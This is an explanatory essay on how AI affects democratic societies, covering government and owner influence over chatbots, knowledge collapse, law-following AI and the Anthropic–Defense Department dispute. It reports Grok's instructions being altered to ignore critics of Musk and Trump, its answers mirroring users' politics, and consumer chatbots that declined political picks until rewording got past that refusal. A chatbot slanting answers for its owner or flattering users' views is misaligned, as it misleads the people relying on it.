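In "catastrophic disconnect", the truth is available but people prefer what their own group believes, and AI learns which sources each person likes. Officials who have let AI do their reading and writing since school also lose the ability to judge its advice. Geipel points to Cold War nuclear false alarms, when people sometimes overrode their instruments. Keeping a human in charge of such decisions helps little if that person never learned to reason without AI.

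In "virtual retreat", people spend so much time in AI-generated worlds that they lose touch with public affairs. A government might then struggle to recruit soldiers or convince people that a foreign threat is real. This is the most speculative of the three scenarios, since it extrapolates from the time people already spend on screens.

Geipel's second scenario assumes that AI's work is shallow and will stay that way for the foreseeable future, which already looks wrong. But better AI also makes it more tempting to skip the reading. He is more convincing about technical fixes. In 2021 the political philosopher Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", independent software that would sort people's social media feeds. Four years later Geipel saw no sign of it catching on, and he doubts that many people will pay for software that shows them things they don't want to see.

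### How governments shape chatbots' answers

Capture is the easiest of these problems to measure, because researchers can ask different chatbots the same question. China's 2023 rules for chatbots require security reviews and oblige companies to uphold "core socialist values". By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered with the internet regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

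Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent and Ernie Bot 32 percent. No American model refused more than about 3 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. An answer like that may do more harm than a refusal, because a user who is refused an answer at least knows that something is missing.

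Chinese training data could explain some of the gap. But the gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, and a model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question. A version of ChatGLM released before the rules took effect refused only 10 percent of the time. These findings suggest that regulation is an important cause, although, as Pan and Xu acknowledge, comparing existing models can't prove it.

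Governments can also influence foreign chatbots, because AI companies train their models on text from the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in a large public training set matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. They then trained an open-weight model further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time.

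Commercial models show the pattern expected from this experiment. In a blind comparison, human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favorable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one 75 percent of the time. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were also more favorable to governments where the press was less free. That last result is only a correlation, but the training experiment shows how state media could cause it.

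State media can dominate the text in a small language more easily than in a large one. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplies up to 17.8 percent of the Uyghur text in web data used for AI. A Uyghur who asks a chatbot about Xinjiang may therefore get an answer that relies heavily on a government's account.

Restrictions can spread across borders in English too. In July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews the company's decisions, published tests of ten commercial models with a user in Australia. The models criticized the authorities in countries such as Japan and the United States much more readily than those in China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand. Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against Thailand's king, according to the Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading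 Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026). The board couldn't tell whether this came from biased training data or from companies' caution about legal risks.

### How owners shape them

The best-documented case of an owner's influence is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI co-founder confirmed this and said an employee had made the change without approval. Users could catch the change because xAI lets the public read these instructions. A change made during training would have been much harder for them to spot.

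The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the New York Times later recreated older versions of Grok from their past instructions and asked each one 41 political questions. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, so Musk could steer his chatbot, but not very precisely.

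In 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions. The table shows the results as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

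Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Shared training data may bias models in the same direction, whatever their owners want. Gemini shows that a company can get balanced answers if it tries. On trans rights, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, which match Musk's public position.

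Another test made the models look much further apart. Researchers at the design studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 percent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The researchers used the developer version and forbade hedging. The consumer apps at first declined to choose, but simple rewording got them to do so.

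The two tests used different versions of Grok and different kinds of questions, so they don't contradict each other. The models' sources may explain part of the gap. Grok cited posts on X, which Musk also owns, in 41 percent of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent, while OpenAI's model often relied on Wikipedia and the Associated Press. Owners may be able to control which sources a model looks up even if they can't fully control what it learned in training.

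A single assistant could also divide its users by tailoring its answers to their politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested whether chatbots would adjust their answers on gun control after a discussion of abortion revealed the user's political identity. Only Grok's answers mirrored the user's politics. If other companies find that customers like this and copy it, liberals and conservatives could ask the same assistant the same question and end up disagreeing more than before.

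Owners can also create reference works. xAI's Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. By March 2026, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). Wikipedia neutrally reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Wikipedia's articles tend to become less biased as more people revise them, but Grokipedia has not reviewed users' edits since about April 2026. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) warns that any government or company with enough computing power could now build something similar.

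Regulating bias also gives governments a way to influence chatbots' answers. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed treating chatbots with "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud. The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)*, an opinion column, objects that the Trump administration would decide what counts as ideological. Vice President JD Vance has since argued that progressive developers will build their worldview into every answer unless Congress acts, as The New Republic's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* reports. The Washington Post's results support the complaint that most chatbots lean left, but they don't show that anyone intended it. A rule that only required companies to publish the instructions they give their chatbots would give officials less power than one that let them judge the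 answers.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

Even an honest assistant could do harm if people stopped adding to the knowledge it draws on. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Studying a case produces both kinds, but people study for the sake of their own case, because the general knowledge they add mostly helps others.

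When a programmer tracks down a rare bug, the fix helps her own company, while a write-up on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, mainly helps strangers. If an AI agent gives her the fix, she has less reason to investigate the bug, and strangers get no write-up.

General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases appear and markets change. With simplified symbols, the model's rule for the stock of general knowledge in the next period is:

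X′ = 1 / (d + 1/(X + C))

Here X is the current stock, C is what people add to it and d is how fast the world changes. Suppose d is 0.1 and both X and C are 5. The new stock is then 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 5, so people add just enough to keep it steady. If AI advice cuts their contributions to 2, the stock falls to about 4.1 in the next period and eventually settles near 3.6.

But contributions wouldn't stay at 2. In the model, knowing the details of a case is worthless without general knowledge to interpret them. As the stock of general knowledge shrinks, people benefit less from studying and do less of it, which shrinks the stock further. Whether it falls to zero depends on how strongly people react to the smaller benefit.

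The critical value is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10 percent drop in the payoff from learning cuts effort by about a third. When little knowledge is left, the effort needed to maintain the stock of knowledge, X, is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity, so the two exponents match at 4. If the elasticity is 6 and the stock halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter but the effort people choose falls to an eighth, so the stock shrinks further and effort falls again.

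If the elasticity is above 4, a community can remain knowledgeable only if it starts with enough knowledge and AI advice is not too accurate. Above a certain accuracy, its knowledge collapses regardless of how much it had at the start. If the elasticity is below 4, a community that starts with any knowledge avoids collapse, but more accurate AI still lowers the level at which its knowledge settles.

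AI advice can therefore make people better off if it is somewhat accurate but worse off if it is very accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest suspending AI advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently limiting its accuracy. This proposal is the weakest part of their paper as practical policy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that no company wants to make its product worse and that countries would have to enforce the limit together. A patient would also reasonably object to a deliberately worse diagnosis.

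Better sharing of what people learn is a more attractive remedy because it always helps in the model, but the benefit grows slowly as more people take part. In very large communities, doubling the AI accuracy that people can safely tolerate requires roughly squaring the number who pool their knowledge, for example from a thousand to a million. Required training also helps, because professionals such as doctors have to study however good the software is. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) explains that in such professions AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it.

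### Whether this is happening

The result depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured and that probably varies a great deal between, say, surgeons and people choosing a phone plan. The model also replaces everyone with a new, identical group in each period. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that adding overlapping generations would change the model's conclusions about stability. That seems plausible, since older people can keep teaching what younger people no longer work out for themselves.

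Some evidence fits the first steps of the model. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. People also read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company sites, where the knowledge still exists but outsiders can't see it.

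The model's riskiest prediction is that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people stop sharing what they know. So far, programming looks like a counterexample. AI has become far better at writing code since 2022, even as activity on Stack Overflow has declined. One likely reason is that AI can learn from its own attempts, since a computer can run a program and check whether it works.

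### AI that makes its own discoveries

AI now adds to general knowledge in mathematics, contrary to the basic model's assumption that it adds nothing. During 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems, and proof-checking software confirmed many of the results.

Acemoglu and colleagues cover this case in an extension that adds a fixed amount of AI-generated knowledge in each period, which makes total collapse impossible because the stock can never reach zero. In the example above, an AI contribution of 3 would replace what people had stopped adding. More accurate personal advice still lowers the stock in this version, but only because the AI's contribution stays fixed. If better AI also makes more discoveries, as Kallel and El Louadi propose, knowledge can grow while people study less.

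The model is therefore a poor guide to fields where a machine can check the answer, but it fits local news, history and politics better. No proof checker can establish whether a mayor took a bribe or a factory is dumping waste in the river. Someone has to request the documents and persuade a frightened employee to talk. AI agents could help read the documents, but they depend on people and institutions that are willing to disclose information.

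It is also unclear who will control discoveries made by AI. University mathematicians usually publish their proofs because their careers depend on it, but a company whose model finds a valuable result can keep it secret. The public could therefore have access to a smaller share of the world's knowledge, even as the total grows.

### Who pays for reporting

News organizations need readers to visit their sites so that they can sell advertisements and subscriptions. Search engines send people to those sites, but an AI answer may satisfy them without a visit. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to the results page, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages that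 had one.

Those figures cover searches of every kind, and Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need little further reading, so they don't prove that AI halves traffic to news sites. But a newspaper that spends months on an investigation can lose money even if millions of people learn what it found.

AI companies can pay publishers directly, and OpenAI has content deals with the Associated Press and Axios. These deals could keep reporters employed, but they also make newsrooms depend on companies they should be investigating. Small local papers have little to bargain with. A decline in journalism would also make capture easier, because state media don't need income from such deals and can keep supplying free text to AI companies while independent publishers close or block access.

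### Tools that could improve public reasoning

The same abilities can also help people form more accurate beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An AI model then responded to each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99 percent of a sample of the AI's claims to be true.

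This is among the best evidence against the idea that committed believers ignore facts. But people who distrust AI companies may never start such a conversation, and the models in other persuasion experiments were less accurate.

Fact-checking notes on social media need less trust in any one company. On X, users propose notes on misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In 2025 the company began letting AI programs propose notes under the same rule. In *Supernotes* (2024), De and colleagues found that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never got one that enough people accepted. They used AI to combine the proposals into a single note that both sides might approve. In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the AI's version to the best existing note 75 percent of the time. The rule blocks notes that please only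 one side, but people on both sides could still approve a false note if they share the false belief.

AI may also help with disagreements that facts alone can't settle. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small British groups wrote their opinions on questions such as immigration. The AI drafted statements the whole group might accept, then revised the winning draft in response to members' criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward. But the mediator didn't check whether opinions rested on facts, and a government running it could tilt the drafts toward its own position. Groups could guard against such bias by having rival systems each write drafts.

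## How a free society could avoid both tyranny and collapse

Better public reasoning helps citizens judge their government, but they also need a government strong enough to protect them and limited enough to leave them free. AI could push a country out of this narrow corridor, into tyranny or collapse. Bullock and colleagues argue that free societies can stay inside it if they deliberately rebuild their institutions, as industrial countries did in the early twentieth century. Factories had made strikes and mass movements powerful, and governments responded with social insurance and formal collective bargaining, which partly weakened populist socialism.

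The argument is mostly conceptual because nobody has run a government with AGI. It covers AI's role at three levels of the state: individual official decisions, the structure of agencies, and the ways citizens tell the government what they want.

### Decisions, agencies and elections

The US tax agency already uses crude software to audit people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to handle. Partly as a result, Black single mothers face more audits. Bullock and colleagues expect better AI to take people's circumstances into account and to check the complicated returns of the rich as well, so an agency that adopts AI too slowly would keep using the cruder system.

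An agency that adopts AI too freely may enforce every rule. In 2022 US regulators had Tesla recall software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do. Police usually ignore a rolling stop at an empty junction, and legislators write many laws expecting that kind of leniency. With cheap monitoring, a government could become much harsher without passing any new laws. AI would also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because nobody can punish an AI system. And if twenty agencies use the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

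One danger is that AI could centralize power within government agencies. A traditional bureaucracy divides decisions among many officials, but one AI system could copy itself to do all their jobs. Government would be faster and more consistent, but a few people at the top could control all of it, with no officials left to object. If agencies hardly change, however, private organizations with thousands of AI agents could outperform them until people stop looking to the state for help. Buying software isn't enough to prevent this. In one field trial, a model correctly identified fake companies, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up.

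At the third level, citizens could have "digital twins", AI models of their preferences that answer consultations or even vote for them. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that represented someone correctly 99 percent of the time would be a reasonable stand-in when that person is busy. Among a million voters, though, a 1 percent error rate means 10,000 wrong votes. These would nearly cancel out if the errors were random, but they could decide a close election if every twin ran on a model with the same political lean. Bullock and colleagues also worry that people who leave politics to a twin give up something valuable even if the twin votes correctly. Keeping the old system has its own risk, because a legislature can't supervise agencies that make millions of AI decisions a day by holding a few hearings a year.

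Their general remedy is to combine AI with human judgment and try new arrangements locally first. But human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewers are rushed, as they were when analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender identified.

### Searches that reveal only what a judge allows

Bullock and colleagues want the state to be able to investigate people without being able to look through everyone's private information. They propose "authorized privacy piercing", in which officials can override privacy protections only in circumstances the law defines.

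Suppose police want to know whose phone was near three burglaries. They could collect the location records of everyone in the area. With privacy-enhancing technology, the records would stay encrypted while a program searched them for phones that were present all three times. The police would learn that there were two such phones, and would need a warrant to learn who owned them.

Requiring a warrant to search people's data protects them from a government looking for opponents, while still letting police solve crimes. Legislators would have to write the rules, courts would have to handle the warrants quickly, and police and phone companies would have to accept a slower and more expensive system. In the United States, Congress would also have to stop agencies from getting around the warrant requirement by buying the same records from brokers. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*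 that the government can legally buy information that Americans have shared with private companies and analyze it in bulk.

A later government could still change the rules or seize the encryption keys. Criminals will also use AI to invent identities and hide money, so police will keep asking for more exceptions.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, and a government that replaces them with AI loses this protection unless the AI is designed to refuse them too. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars call such systems "law-following AI". For autonomous weapons, Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal panel control of an off switch, or training the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate oversight. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including for police, and give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution,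 access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

These rules would protect mainly against coups and crackdowns that need few human participants. Legislators would have to pass them, and armies would have to accept weapons that might disobey. AI companies would have to let outsiders test their models for secret loyalties.

A law-following AI is only as good as the law. Iran's judiciary prosecuted thousands of protesters, and an AI that obeyed Iranian courts would have helped prosecute them. Such an AI is most useful in a country whose courts still work, when someone tries to overthrow them. Even there, many orders are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. Developers could have the AI refuse obvious crimes, such as an attack on parliament, and refer doubtful orders to a court. But an enemy who could forge a court order might then disable an army that relied on the AI.

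### Estonia's faster government

Legal limits don't help people whose government is too slow to protect them. Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people, shows what a faster government might look like. Since 2001, the X-Road system has let the country's public databases exchange records securely. Each agency keeps its own data and requests what it needs from the others, so people don't have to give the state the same information repeatedly. They sign documents with a digital ID and can check online which officials have looked at many of their records.

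AI could speed up government decisions. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get approved, and he expects AI to produce many more candidates than regulators can handle. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and parts of clinical trials. This kind of reform protects against fragmentation, because people have less reason to turn to private courts and regulators if the public ones work. Agencies would have to share data and give up their own procedures, and the public would have to trust a digital ID.

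Trust in a central digital ID like Estonia's can be misplaced. Iran has one too, and uses it to link people to their online activity. Estonians are protected by independent courts and records of who accesses their data, but a government that controlled both could remove those protections. A shared system can also fail everywhere at once. In 2017 researchers found a flaw that could have let attackers copy the digital identities on roughly 750,000 Estonian cards, and the government suspended the cards until their owners updated them. Larger countries would find the model harder to adopt, since Estonia built much of its administration afresh after regaining independence in 1991.

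### Technology that favors defense

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as indoor air cleaning to stop infections, more secure software and community fact-checking. One of his historical examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it easier to defend without a powerful central government.

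Defensive technology protects against small groups that could do enormous damage, which weakens the case for watching everyone. If a virus can barely spread indoors, a government has less reason to monitor every biology student. Project Glasswing applied this idea to software. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed government officials before making the model available outside the company. Defenders could then start fixing flaws before attackers had a similar model.

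This proposal needs the least agreement, because a hospital can install air filters without a law or a treaty. But much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer, so governments or donors would have to pay a large share of the cost. It also won't work equally well against every threat. Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology, and that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyberattacks. Some defenses also protect dangerous people, since encryption can hide a terrorist cell and cheap interceptors can guard a dictator's palace.

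### Anthropic against the Defense Department

In 2026 a bitter dispute arose over two limits on the state's use of AI. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

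Anthropic argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch.

The department held that the military decides how to use its tools within the law, and that no company should have a veto. The Justice Department argued that the restrictions created uncertainty and could disable military systems during an operation, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer, writing for a think tank aligned with President Trump, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he does not accept that the supplier of a critical system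 can reserve control over lawful military uses.

Much of the disagreement about surveillance depends on the word "lawful". Agencies can legally buy personal data in bulk, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out the surveillance Anthropic feared. Congress could settle much of this disagreement by changing the law. The argument about weapons is harder to settle because it concerns both whether the technology works and who gets to judge whether it works.

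On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day, the department's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

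Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits, with opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Contracts for military information systems | Defense contracts, and possibly civilian agencies after a review |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
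| Early decision | Blocked the designation, March 26 | Refused to pause it, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The statute concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. In Washington, the majority thought the risk of tampering was real enough. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trains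 the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

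The dispute shows how little a contract can do by itself. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The department also had other suppliers. Common Dreams reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had already signed an agreement and that Google was close to one. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The two limits were also narrow. Claude helped rank targets in Iran from the first day of the war, which the terms apparently allowed as long as people made the final decisions.

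The courts did better. A company sued the military during a war, made it disclose its reasons and won one of its two cases. But the split is a problem for law-following AI. Although the two courts applied different statutes, they considered much the same conduct and disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. An AI designed to obey only lawful orders might have had no clear answer either.

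Such limits would be better set in a law passed by Congress than in a contract, because a law would bind every supplier and voters could change it. Amodei himself argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats advanced AI systems as a fourth center of power beside the people, the state and companies, with each checking the others. That design relies on working liberal institutions, which a country in trouble may lack.

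### Whether the limits would survive a rival or an attack

The main objection to all these proposals is that they may leave a free society too weak to defend itself against rivals that don't adopt them. If China's army uses AI without restrictions, an American army with restrictions could lose.

How serious this is depends on the limit. A ban on armed drones in American cities would barely hinder the US in a war with China, and Amodei accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies. Limits on domestic surveillance are a somewhat greater handicap, since they could make it harder to find saboteurs like the Ukrainian agents who hid drones in Russian trucks. Requiring human approval for each shot is the greatest handicap. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve a target and the enemy's drones arrive in five, the army will either drop the rule or lose the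 fight. Competition is therefore most likely to weaken limits on the battlefield, and governments have a much weaker excuse for dropping the ones that protect their own citizens.

Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials reject the objection even in the Anthropic case. They told the appeals court that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

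War can also make judges more cautious. In April, the Washington court refused to pause the designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of military AI purchases "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company had to wait more than five months for a full ruling. A person the government had wrongly put under surveillance could suffer a great deal in that time.

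Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies to make restraint easier. Members would share chips, defend one another and keep advanced hardware from their adversaries, and each would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. If the coalition stayed well ahead, its members could accept some limits that slowed them down. But the coalition would struggle to discipline its strongest member. If the United States abandoned the limits, allies that depended on its chips and its army could hardly expel it.

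A mass-casualty attack would be a more sudden test. Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after September 11, 2001, and the government later relied on it to secretly collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. So a democracy can restore a limit it has given up, but in this case doing so took more than a decade and required an insider willing to talk. If an AI system did the same work with a handful of staff, far fewer people would be in a position to expose it.

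Even a small yearly risk of such an attack adds up. If the chance is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one attack in 30 years is about 45 percent. Defensive technology that halved the yearly risk would lower this to about 26 percent, a large improvement but still too high to assume that no attack will happen.

Governments could prepare by deciding in advance which emergency powers they would use and when those powers would end. Expiry dates alone are not enough, since legislatures can extend them, as Congress repeatedly did with parts of the Patriot Act. Requiring agencies to delete data on people they no longer suspect would be harder to undo, because a later government could restart collection but could not recover the deleted records.

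## How likely each scenario is

Whether preparations like these are worthwhile depends partly on how likely each scenario is. The scenarios themselves are a poor guide to this, because vivid descriptions make a future seem more likely than it is.

### Why detailed scenarios seem too likely

Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture, but it also has to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. A second group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher odds, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

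Hammond's private cities depend on at least five steps: the US government keeps falling behind, businesses move their disputes to private courts, robots become cheap, cities turn into companies, and the US government lets those cities run their own borders. If each step has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 17 percent (0.7⁵). That estimate is too high, because the US government is unlikely to give up control of its borders. If that step has only a 20 percent chance, the total falls to about 5 percent.

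Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can also make it look too unlikely, because one step often makes another more likely. The Centre for Future Generations discarded scenarios with an arms race in which AI could not yet speed up AI research, because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a security priority without that ability. Multiplying the probabilities of an arms race and of AI speeding up AI research as if they were unrelated would therefore give too low a figure for both happening.

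An outcome can also come about in several ways. If fragmentation could happen in three unrelated ways, each with about a 17 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 42 percent. Hammond's particular story can therefore be unlikely even if fragmentation of some kind is not.

### What each scenario still needs

The table lists the main conditions for each scenario and whether they hold in late 2026.

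| Scenario | Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance state that nobody can overthrow | Police can identify people after a protest | Yes in China, probably in Iran |
| | Software can pick out opponents before they act | Not shown |
| | Machines can replace most soldiers and officials | No |
| Fragmentation | Private bodies can do much of the state's work more cheaply | In a few areas |
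| | Governments fall behind | In some countries |
| | States can't or won't take power back | Only where armed groups already hold territory |
| Degraded information environment | Convincing fakes are cheap | Yes |
| | Many people believe fakes or dismiss real evidence | Not shown on a large scale |
| | People stop trusting any common source | Partly |
| Free societies adapt | Courts enforce limits on the state's use of AI | Partly |
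| | Public agencies use AI well enough to stay useful | In a few countries |
| | Defenses keep up with cheap attacks | Partly |

The most likely outcome in the table is surveillance that makes protest rarer and more dangerous. Several countries already have it, because it requires only police who can identify protesters afterward. A regime that nobody can overthrow would also need machines to do the work of soldiers, and in January Iran's rulers still depended on men who were willing to shoot. The likelihood of such a regime depends largely on how fast armies automate.

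The main obstacle to fragmentation is that governments are unwilling to give up power. Honduras, for example, took back the powers it had given Próspera. Armed groups don't need a government's permission, so militias in weak states are more likely to cause fragmentation than companies in rich ones.

Adaptation needs many things to go right, but each of its conditions exists somewhere. The United States matters most because its companies lead in AI, but its limits on government are weakening. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses data from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy with the help of thousands of experts. The report's measure of how well Congress can check the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over 100 years. Elections have so far been largely unaffected.

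### Hammond's predictions for 2024 to 2027

Some of Hammond's forecast can already be checked. In Part III of his series for the Foundation for American Innovation, he described what he expected between 2024 and 2027, so those predictions have about a year left to come true.

He expected the vast majority of online content to become synthetic. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran 490,000 English-language webpages through an AI detector. In a sample from July 2026, 10 percent of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the share was 35 percent. Price (2026), in *New Research*, reports that researchers from Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive also found a share of roughly 35 percent for websites that were new in mid-2025.

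These figures are incomplete. Pew Research Center, the polling organization that published the webpage study, says that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carried a publication date and that the sample probably contains too few sites with paywalls or logins. The detector also read only text, so images, videos and social media posts could be more synthetic than webpages. But 35 percent of new pages is far from a vast majority, so the prediction has not come true so far, and AI text would have to spread much faster for it to do so by the end of 2027. AI text is also rare where people look for official information, at around 1 percent of pages on .gov and .edu domains.

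Hammond's next prediction, that shared narratives would break down, is harder to score because he set no threshold. Trust in news is one possible measure. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, 61 percent of Americans had at least some trust in national news organizations. The figure was 62 percent in September 2026, after a low of 56 percent a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026). Over those four years, the gap in trust between Democrats and Republicans shrank from 35 points to 23.

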